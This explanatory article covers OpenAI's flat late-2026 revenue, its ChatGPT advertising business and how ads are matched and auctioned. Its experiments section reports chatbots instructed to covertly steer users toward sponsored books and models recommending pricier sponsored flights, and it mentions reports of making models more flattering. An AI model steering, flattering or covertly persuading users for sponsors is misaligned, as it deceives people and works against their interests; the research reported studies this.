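# OpenAI's advertising and cybersecurity businesses at the end of 2026

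## The December 2026 revenue report and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in 2022. It has four main sources of revenue. Individuals pay monthly subscriptions for fuller versions of ChatGPT, and organisations sign enterprise contracts that cover their staff. Software developers pay by usage for OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to its models. Since early 2026 OpenAI has also sold advertising, which it shows to people who use ChatGPT for free or on the cheapest subscription. By the autumn of 2026 it had more than 100 million paying users, and consumers and businesses each brought in about half of its revenue, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

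On 3 December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that this revenue had been flat for two months, at a pace of about $50 billion a year. In its quoted replies, OpenAI did not dispute the figure but pointed to its newer advertising and cybersecurity businesses. It sells the cybersecurity products under the name Daybreak to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI is privately held and does not publish full accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaked investor documents, unnamed sources and short official statements. The figures from these sources use different definitions, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between them.

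### What a run rate measures

The $50 billion is an annualized revenue run rate, which scales the revenue of a short period, such as a month or a single day, up to twelve months. A company that takes in $1 billion in September has a September run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in the other eleven months. Recognized revenue, by contrast, is what a company earned and recorded in a given period under accounting rules. Reuters noted in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* that analysts consider the run rate sometimes misleading. It is popular among fast-growing startups because it reflects their most recent and usually highest revenue.

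The two measures give very different figures for OpenAI's third quarter. Revenue for the three months to the end of September was about $10 billion, OpenAI's first quarter at that level, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Four such quarters would total $40 billion. But OpenAI told investors that it had ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Both figures can be true because sales rose steeply during the quarter. The $10 billion is the total for all three months, while the $50 billion is the annual rate at the end of them.

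Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the run rate rose by 70% over the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). A run rate of $50 billion at the end of September therefore implies one of about $29.4 billion at the end of June (50 / 1.7). If it rose evenly, it averaged $39.7 billion a year over the quarter, which would produce $9.9 billion in three months, almost exactly the reported revenue.

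The result is slightly different if the run rate is the latest month's revenue times twelve. September revenue would then have been about $4.2 billion. Assuming equal percentage growth each month, August revenue would have been $3.5 billion and July revenue $2.9 billion, for a total of $10.6 billion over the three months. The rounded figures fit either method fairly well, so they do not show which one OpenAI uses.

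OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Fortune, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), published by the news site Futurism, states that OpenAI takes its subscription income for a given period and adds an estimate of a full year's customer usage, extrapolated from recent data. Landymore names no source for this description, but it probably came from the Wall Street Journal, which the article uses for its account of OpenAI's sales. OpenAI has not confirmed the method.

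If the description is right, it matters especially for metered products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company collects $2 billion a month from subscriptions and took in $500 million from metered use in the latest week. Multiplying the subscriptions by 12 and the metered use by 52 gives a run rate of $24 billion plus $26 billion, or $50 billion. If metered use had brought in only $400 million in each of the previous three weeks, the whole month's revenue times 12 would be $44.4 billion. The busy week would have added more than $5 billion to the headline figure, an increase that could disappear after a quiet week.

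Revenue also depends on which sales are counted, and this caused confusion about OpenAI's figures in the autumn. In September several news outlets put its run rate at close to $70 billion. In October the figure became $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of business. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was an attempt to make OpenAI comparable with its rival Anthropic. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both treatments comply with American accounting rules.

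The source of the $70 billion figure is disputed. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors at a separate event. A source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI, and The Information traced it to an estimate by one unnamed investor, as Dina recounts. The $50 billion figure for the end of November matches the one OpenAI gave investors for the end of September, so the plateau does not seem to result from a change in accounting.

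### What the Journal reported

The Journal's sources said that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier. One source said this was about 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to 박's (2026) Korean summary of the report, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. The Guardian described the gap as "almost a fifth", as quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). After the third-quarter acceleration, neither consumers nor businesses had raised their spending as much as OpenAI expected.

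The sources laid much of the blame on GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, which had a weak reception. Forlini adds that several early testers publicly said they disliked it. One "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, but praised the feature that lets OpenAI's software operate a computer. These reactions are thin evidence about spending, because early testers are mostly developers and enthusiasts, and their opinions do little to explain why tens of millions of ordinary subscribers did or did not pay more. The judgement of the Journal's sources is stronger evidence because they presumably know the sales figures, though their names and positions are not public.

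Another possible explanation is competition, which Forlini says is especially strong for business customers, many of whom Anthropic has won. Google's Neon model was also gaining market share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and Amazon had just released its first open model, Ergo. But Neon appeared in late November and Ergo in December, too late to explain much of a plateau that began in early October. Price cuts may also have contributed. Bloomberg credited "aggressive price cuts" with helping OpenAI regain momentum in the third quarter, but a company that charges less per request needs more requests to earn the same amount. Usage could therefore have kept rising while revenue stayed flat, though no public figures show whether it did.

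Technology shares also fell on the news. On 4 December the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12%, while South Korea's Kospi index lost 5.2%. Senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing the day before, so OpenAI's figures caused only part of the fall.

### The target that OpenAI missed

Neither the Journal nor Fortune gives the target itself, but their figures imply it. If $50 billion is 20% below the internal outlook, the outlook was about $62.5 billion (50 / 0.8), and the gap is about $12.5 billion a year. If "almost a fifth" means 19%, the target was about $61.7 billion.

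An earlier forecast supports the estimate. In October OpenAI told prospective investors to expect annualized revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, Bloomberg reported. (This forecast is separate from the disputed $70 billion for September and, as far as the reports show, uses OpenAI's own method of counting.) To get from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months, the run rate had to grow by about 11.9% a month. After two months at that rate, it would have reached $62.6 billion. This is close enough to the estimate to suggest that the internal outlook was the end-of-November value implied by the investor forecast, or something near it. To reach $70 billion on time, OpenAI would need 40% growth in December alone.

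| Point in time | Annualized run rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion | Reuters, in KSL |
| End of June | about $29 billion | derived from Friar's 70% growth |
| End of September | about $50 billion | OpenAI to investors, in Dina |
| End of November | about $50 billion | the Journal's sources, in Forlini |
| End of November, internal outlook | about $62.5 billion | derived from the 20% shortfall |
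| End of December, forecast | $70 billion or more | Bloomberg, in Dina |

OpenAI can miss this internal run-rate target by a fifth and still come within about $0.1 billion of its revenue forecast for 2026. The company recently told investors to expect $35 billion for the full year and nearly $13 billion for the fourth quarter, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. A run rate that stays at $50 billion from October to December yields $12.5 billion. Adding $10 billion for the third quarter, $6.7 billion for the second and about $5.7 billion for the first (the second-quarter figure was an 18% increase) brings the total to $34.9 billion. OpenAI may also have already known about the plateau when it made the forecast.

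The problem is OpenAI's 2027 forecast of about $105 billion in revenue, three times the figure for 2026 and more than twice the current pace. To meet it, OpenAI has to make up the growth it expected in October and November by growing faster later.

### What OpenAI said and what the reporters wrote

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Journal that the company was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. The spokesperson said that advertising "is scaling rapidly" and that OpenAI was "unlocking significant new commercial opportunities in areas like cybersecurity". OpenAI said advertising was already growing, but the cybersecurity opportunities it described may or may not already bring in money.

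In Fortune's article of 4 December, Forlini quotes the spokesperson as saying that advertising is "scaling rapidly". The next sentence, which calls the cybersecurity products of the Daybreak program another major focus, is Forlini's own description. OpenAI made no claim in Fortune about how fast Daybreak is growing, and neither of its quoted statements includes a revenue figure for cybersecurity. Friar did give a figure for advertising, a $3 billion annualized run rate after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

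According to 박's summary, OpenAI also told the Journal that it is preparing a new family of models for emerging markets such as cybersecurity and intends to extend ChatGPT advertising more widely. These plans concern future sales and do not show what happened to sales in October and November.

OpenAI also told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. It had made the same point two days earlier in response to a report about its spending, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a similar claim in early November and added that the enterprise business now contributed more than half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

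The claim is plausible. If enterprise sales made up half of the $50 billion at the end of September, they were running at $25 billion a year, and if they had doubled, they were running at $12.5 billion at the end of June. Their growth would then account for about 60% of the total increase over the quarter, and consumer revenue would have grown by almost half.

However, the claim covers the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, before the plateau began, so it does not answer the Journal's report. Total revenue has been flat since then, so either enterprise revenue has also stopped growing or a decline elsewhere in the business has offset its growth. OpenAI has not published a breakdown for October or November that would show which.

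### Losses, cash and the planned flotation

A growing company can run large losses for years if investors believe its revenue will catch up with its costs. OpenAI has relied on that belief more than most companies, which is why two months of flat revenue attracted so much attention.

News reports give two figures for OpenAI's third-quarter loss, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion. The Journal, which saw documents on the results, reported the smaller figure as the adjusted operating loss, which excludes the cost of paying employees in shares. That cost was $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界, which drew on the same Journal coverage. Adding it back gives the $13.5 billion operating loss that the Financial Times reported and Landymore repeats.

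The third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion gives an operating margin (operating profit or loss as a share of revenue) of -109%, which matches the figure in the Journal. In the second quarter, an adjusted loss of $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion gave a margin of about -150%. The margin improved because revenue rose by almost half while the loss grew by only 8%. Counting share-based pay, the third-quarter margin was about -135%. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, though part of the difference in revenue comes from how the two companies count partner sales.

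OpenAI's margin improved only because sales grew, since its loss kept rising. With revenue flat, any further increase in costs would lower the margin again.

Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash payments exceed its cash receipts. It differs from the operating loss because some costs involve no immediate payment and some payments are not immediately counted as costs. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is 80% higher than the $25 billion it forecast in February. 杨 explains that most of the money goes on computing capacity and hardware, including a custom chip and a consumer device. In early 2026 OpenAI put the total cost of its computing agreements up to 2030 at about $750 billion.

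OpenAI is in no danger of running out of money soon. A source familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, and 박 cites the same amount as the company's own figure for the end of September. The Information's figure for that date, "more than $100 billion", is consistent with this. At a burn of $40 billion to $45 billion a year, $130 billion would last about three years. That calculation relies on the forecast for 2027, which assumes $105 billion of revenue. If revenue fell short and spending stayed the same, the burn would rise by the amount of the shortfall. The $12.5 billion gap, sustained for a year, would raise it by more than a quarter.

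It would also exceed what OpenAI has recently raised. In November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had raised the first $11 billion of a new funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Financial Times has since reported that the company is struggling to fill the $20 billion round, even after cutting both its target valuation and the amount. Forlini suggests that slowing revenue growth could be one reason. Investors who bought in October relied on a forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year, while those still deciding know that the run rate was $50 billion with a month to go.

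OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. It decided against listing in 2026, citing safety concerns over AI, according to the Guardian. Public investors have shown they are willing to buy shares in AI companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in November, and on 4 December its shares stood 45% above their offer price. Before OpenAI can sell shares to the public, it will have to publish audited revenue and losses, including those for the last quarter of 2026.

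## The first ads in ChatGPT, January to May 2026

The advertising business that OpenAI pointed to in December was less than a year old, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had once hoped to do without ads. In a 2024 talk at Harvard University, he said that he hated ads and found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us," he added, as quoted by the website SmarterX. SmarterX dates the talk to May, while Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dates it to October. May is more likely, because Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) covers Altman's visit to the campus that month.

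Altman accepted that ads had given the early internet a business model, but he objected that they set users' interests against those of the company providing the service. Critics made much the same argument when OpenAI changed its position on ads.

In December 2024 a representative said OpenAI had no current plans for advertising (Axios, *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads*, 2024). Preparations began in 2025. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, interviewed candidates to lead a team that would bring ads to ChatGPT, according to the online marketing trade site PPC Land (2026). On 2 December 2025 Altman postponed the project in an internal "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT first. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States.

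Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, but OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every answer. The company burned through about $8 billion of cash in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (Olson, 2026), which took its quick reversal on ads as a sign of financial pressure. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. OpenAI expected "low billions" of dollars from ads that year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI itself said that ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits. Both explanations can be true, because ad revenue can help pay for free use.

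### The principles and the rules

In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Simo set out five principles:

- Mission alignment: advertising always supports OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and helps make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. They are separate from the answers and clearly labelled.
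- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them user data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads. OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid tier without them.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT, and it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

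The privacy principle keeps conversations from advertisers, but OpenAI still uses them to choose which ads to show. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. The principles are OpenAI's own promises, and the announcement names no outside body with the power to enforce them.

The test began on 9 February for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go tiers. OpenAI had launched Go there in January at $8 a month. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education tiers continued to have no ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Each ad appeared below the answer, labelled as sponsored and visually separated from it. Users could dismiss an ad, find out why they were seeing it and delete their ad data.

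Free users could also switch ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages and, according to OpenAI's help page, the loss of tools such as image generation. Under the February rules, only Free users had this option. Go subscribers, who paid $8 a month, had to give up their subscription or move to Plus, which costs $20 a month, if they wanted no ads.

OpenAI did not show ads to anyone who gave an age under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18. According to the help page, the prediction uses the person's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day they use ChatGPT, usage patterns and the general topics discussed. This prediction will mistake some teenagers for adults and exclude some adults from ads. Ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics, which OpenAI said included health, mental health and politics. They also did not appear in Temporary Chats.

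According to the help page, ChatGPT cannot by default see the ads shown to a user. Because the ads are not part of the model's input, it cannot tilt an answer towards them. This safeguards the independence of answers better than an instruction to ignore the ads would. It does not prevent slower influences, such as training future models in ways that produce more occasions for advertising.

### The pilot's first results

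OpenAI gave its first figures on 26 March, just over six weeks after launch. A spokesperson told Reuters that the pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue and had more than 600 advertisers (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*).

The $100 million milestone was an annual run rate, equal to about $8 million a month. Even at that pace from the first day, six weeks of ads would have brought in only about $11.5 million. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was nearly $23 billion at an annual rate, so advertising made up less than half of one percent of the business. The run rate was also far below the "low billions" reportedly expected for the year, although a test in one country with a restricted group of advertisers was never likely to come close.

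Dividing $100 million by 600 advertisers gives an average of about $167,000 a year each. That is less than the $200,000 minimum the first brands had to commit, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, so many later advertisers had probably joined on easier terms or had only just begun to spend. The spokesperson also said that nearly 80% of small and medium-sized businesses had signalled interest in ChatGPT ads. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which businesses OpenAI asked and what it counted as interest.

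About 85% of users, presumably those on the Free and Go tiers, were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. OpenAI presented the difference as room to grow without adding users. Part of the gap will be hard to close, because some eligible users don't open ChatGPT every day and others may ask only about topics where OpenAI's rules exclude ads, such as medical symptoms. The rest depends on how often OpenAI has a relevant ad and chooses to show it.

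On the day it released these figures, OpenAI said it would begin pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the coming weeks. On 7 May it announced plans for the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It had also hired David Dugan, a former Meta advertising executive, to lead its global ad sales.

### The case against ads in a chatbot

Zoë Hitzig, who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the ad test began, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. She explained why in a New York Times essay that compared OpenAI to Facebook. The Indian newspaper DT Next republished it in full as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

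Hitzig does not consider ads immoral, and she expected the first version to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worried about later versions. Once a company depends on advertising revenue, she argued, it has a strong incentive to override any rule that limits that revenue. Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and gradually abandoned both commitments under the same pressure. She thought the stakes were higher for ChatGPT because people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly on the assumption that it had no ulterior motive.

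She also cited reports that OpenAI already optimizes for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. The fifth principle says that OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but this does not clearly rule out optimizing for the number of people who return each day. Both measures help determine how many ads a company can show.

Hitzig proposed three alternatives to relying on OpenAI's promises. Business customers could pay a surcharge to fund free access. A board of independent experts and user representatives could have binding authority over which conversational data OpenAI may use for ads. A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could also control the data. OpenAI's principles contain nothing like the proposed board, trust or cooperative.

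She was forecasting the effects of years of commercial pressure, so the first few months could neither confirm nor refute her argument. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) still described the company's ads as labelled, separate from answers and without influence on them. By the company's own account, the central rule still applied after the expansion to more than 40 countries.

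Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took a firmer position in early February. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promised that Claude would have no sponsored links beside conversations or product placements within them. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to use the conversation to sell something.

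Anthropic argued that separating ads from answers would not fully solve the problem, because a company showing ads would still earn more when people spent longer in the app and came back more often, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. It accepted that transparent or opt-in ads might avoid some of these concerns, and promised to explain its reasons if it changed its mind.

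Anthropic also used its decision to refuse ads to sell Claude. Its Super Bowl campaign carried the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Tangermann's *Sam Altman Is Spiraling* reports that Altman called the commercials funny and then complained at length that they were unfair. Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, since it earns its money from enterprise contracts and subscriptions and, as Hitzig noted, has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. That is a reason to discount the campaign's moral tone, but it does not weaken the argument about incentives.

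### OpenAI's reply on trust

OpenAI responded with its own measurements. In its 26 March update, it wrote, "We're seeing no impact on consumer trust metrics," and reported low dismissal rates and increasingly relevant ads. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong".

Neither statement includes a figure. OpenAI did not say what it asked users, how many it asked or how large a change it could have detected. It also did not say whether it compared people who saw ads with similar people who did not. That comparison is important because so few users saw ads on any one day. In a hypothetical case where a trust score fell by five points among the fifth of users who saw an ad, the average for all users would fall by only one point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. A low dismissal rate is also ambiguous, since people may leave an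 ad alone if they find it useful or if they have stopped noticing it.

An earlier experiment suggests that a label can lower trust. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot that, in some conditions, worked targeted ads into its answers. People found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it disclosed the ads. They rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Almost half of the participants noticed no ads even when the chatbot disclosed them. These ads were inside the answer, so the result may not apply to ads in a separate box below it. Still, answers with hidden ads scored best in this experiment, so a company cannot infer from high trust scores that its ads are harmless.

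### Experiments on steering users

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the most relevant test of whether a chatbot can change what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book from a real catalogue to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

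Each participant used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In some groups the system only placed sponsored books first, while in others the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose them. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

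| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot described the books neutrally. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, that share more than doubled. Labels and a warning lowered it by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

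In every chat group, the chatbot included the sponsored books in its own recommendations, whereas OpenAI puts a labelled ad below an answer that the advertiser has not influenced. The neutral chatbot is the closest match to ChatGPT's ads, and its effect was small. Participants also had little at stake, and only about a third kept their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. The experiment therefore shows how easily a chatbot can sway a choice that people care little about, and someone choosing a mortgage might be harder to persuade.

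The experiment does expose a weakness in OpenAI's reply, because trust metrics measure only what users notice. When the chatbot was openly persuading, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. People in every chat group, including those the chatbot was steering, were more satisfied than people who used the search page, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would have seen an improvement.

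Models will also readily favour a sponsor when their operator asks them to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with instructions that encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a recommendation, the assistant had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so in about 50% of trials, compared with 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

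Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated the flight experiment on twelve models, found that a short request for a table was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. This helps only users who suspect a problem and know to ask for a table.

Again, the ads were inside the answer, and the model had information about the sponsors. The results show what would probably happen if OpenAI gave ChatGPT that information. They do not show that ChatGPT's answers are biased, because by default it has no information about which ads a user sees. Keeping sponsor information from the model is therefore more important than labeling the ads.

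The evidence on placement favours OpenAI's choice. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and inserted the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared these versions in pairs, with and without a sponsorship label, making 18,576 judgments. Their choices were used to score each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 means that people neither favoured nor avoided a position.

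People preferred labelled ads after the answer, with a score of 0.364, compared with 0.252 late in the answer and 0.176 before it. They also said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad if it came after the answer. When ads had no label, people liked them best late in the answer, with a score of 0.352, compared with 0.281 after it. All of these ads were part of the response text, not a separate box, and nobody compared them with an answer that had no ad.

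If the same holds in ChatGPT, OpenAI loses little by keeping labelled ads at the bottom, because that position suits both users and advertisers. The incentive that worried Hitzig is stronger for persuasion, where Salvi and colleagues measured a rise from 26.8% to 61.2%. In its January announcement, OpenAI said that people might soon be able to ask questions about an ad before buying. The model would then be discussing an advertiser's product with a potential customer, which is much closer to the persuasion experiments than showing an ad below an answer is. A "Sponsored" label made little difference in those experiments.

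## How ChatGPT ads are chosen, sold and measured

Suppose a fictional company, Alder Doors, wants to advertise its replacement doors for kitchen cabinets in ChatGPT, and a user on the Free tier is planning to renovate her small kitchen. She will see Alder's ad only if OpenAI's system matches it to her conversation and the ad then wins an auction. Alder also has to find out whether the ad earned back its cost.

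### Placing the order

In February 2026 a company like Alder could not have taken part. OpenAI sold the first campaigns directly to a small group of advertisers. It charged $60 per thousand views and offered little targeting, according to *Eric Seufert* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with the advertising analyst. At that price, the $200,000 minimum that Forrester reported for the first brands bought about 3.3 million views.

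OpenAI then brought in intermediaries, including the agency groups Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP and technology firms such as Adobe, Criteo and StackAdapt. On 5 May it began rolling out a beta version of Ads Manager, according to *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Businesses can use it to register, set budgets and bids, upload ads and track results without a salesperson. OpenAI said that by the end of August small and medium-sized businesses made up "a material share" of its ad business.

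Advertisers can now also buy ChatGPT ads through software they already use. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced links with HubSpot, where companies keep customer records, and Shopify, which runs online shops. In November, OpenAI added Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads on websites. An OpenAI spokesperson said the aim was to fit advertisers' established workflows, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026). Sources for The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* said the deals were meant to fill unused ad space. If so, ChatGPT has more conversations that could carry an ad than suitable ads to show.

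OpenAI's system determines where an ad appears, whichever route the advertiser takes. Alder uses Ads Manager to set up a campaign with a budget and a goal, and supplies a title, a short description, an image and a page on its website. It can also write context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where its product may be relevant. Alder's hint is "people deciding between new kitchen cabinets and new doors". According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, hints guide the matching but do not work as exact keywords or guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation.

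OpenAI's *Create ads for ChatGPT* recommends giving each version of an ad a different angle, so Alder writes one ad about price and another about how quickly a fitter can finish the job.

### From a conversation to a shortlist

The user first asks how long a kitchen renovation takes. She later mentions a budget of $8,000 and says the sink has to stay where it is, then asks whether new doors would be enough. On its own, that last question could be about the front door of a house.

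On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a technical account of its ad system, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the main steps. The system first turns the context of the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts about similar things have similar numbers, so an ad for cabinet doors can match a conversation about refreshing a kitchen even if they share few words. An index then finds ads with similar embeddings without comparing the conversation with every ad. Such indexes trade some accuracy for speed, so they miss some good matches.

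Next, a language model with extra training for this task reads the chat and selects candidate ads. This step should exclude irrelevant advertisers, such as the sellers of front doors. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom model that infers what the user wants from several turns of the chat.

Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* gives an example of why identifying a user's plans is worth money. One person asks for hotels on the monorail at Disney World, and another asks how to get around Disney World without a car. Both may be planning the same trip, but only the first question looks like shopping. A system that can identify the plan behind both questions can show both people a hotel ad.

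Suppose the model nominates an ad from Alder, one from a chain of kitchen showrooms and one from a cookware shop. The system checks each ad for eligibility, relevance and engagement (presumably the chance that the user will respond to it). Filters apply the advertisers' targeting and OpenAI's policies, control how fast each campaign spends its budget, and remove duplicates. If Alder has used up its budget, the filters remove its ad, however relevant it is.

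An auction then sets the placement and the price. According to Osmundson's summary, the language model also runs the auction, but EconoTimes reports that a separate tool does. A separate tool would let OpenAI apply the same pricing rule in every conversation, although a model may still produce the relevance scores used in the rule.

After the auction, a final check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. The user then sees Alder's labelled ad below ChatGPT's answer. The ad services run separately from the system that writes the answer, so ad delays do not hold up the answer.

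Most ChatGPT answers carry no ad. The marketing company Evertune ran more than 401,000 prompts in 12 categories between 21 May and 8 June and found an ad in one out of eight responses (*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*). Evertune's business is tracking brands, so its prompts probably lean towards shopping, and the rate across all conversations is likely to be lower.

In October, OpenAI announced a test of another ad format, visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). If the user asked for a picture of her kitchen with green doors, she might see an ad from Alder while she waited.

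Since September OpenAI has also been testing Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an ad chat with an agent that the business sponsors. Alder's agent, for example, could answer questions about measurements and then recommend Alder's doors. Such an agent could use the kind of persuasion that Salvi and colleagues tested, although the user at least chooses to talk to it and should know that a company is paying for it.

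### A worked auction

OpenAI describes its method as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It has not published the formula, so the scoring rule and numbers below are an illustration modelled on how search engines have long sold ads.

Each advertiser sets a maximum bid, the most it will pay for a click. The system gives each ad a relevance score between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the bid. The ad with the highest result wins.

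| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Doors | $4.00 | 0.9 | 3.60 |
| Kitchen showrooms | $5.00 | 0.6 | 3.00 |
| Cookware shop | $3.00 | 0.3 | 0.90 |

Alder wins although the showrooms bid more. It pays $3.33 a click, the minimum it needed to beat the showrooms, which is their result divided by Alder's relevance (3.00 / 0.9). To win, the showrooms would have needed to bid more than $6.00 (3.60 / 0.6). In a second-price auction without relevance weights, they would have won with their $5.00 bid and paid $4.00.

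Under this rule, Alder has little reason to bid more or less than a click is worth to it. If a click is worth $4.00 and Alder bids $3.00, its result falls to 2.70 and it loses a click it could have bought for $3.33. If it bids $6.00, it still pays $3.33 here but risks paying more than $4.00 in another auction. However, an advertiser that cannot afford every worthwhile click may do better by bidding less and buying cheaper ones.

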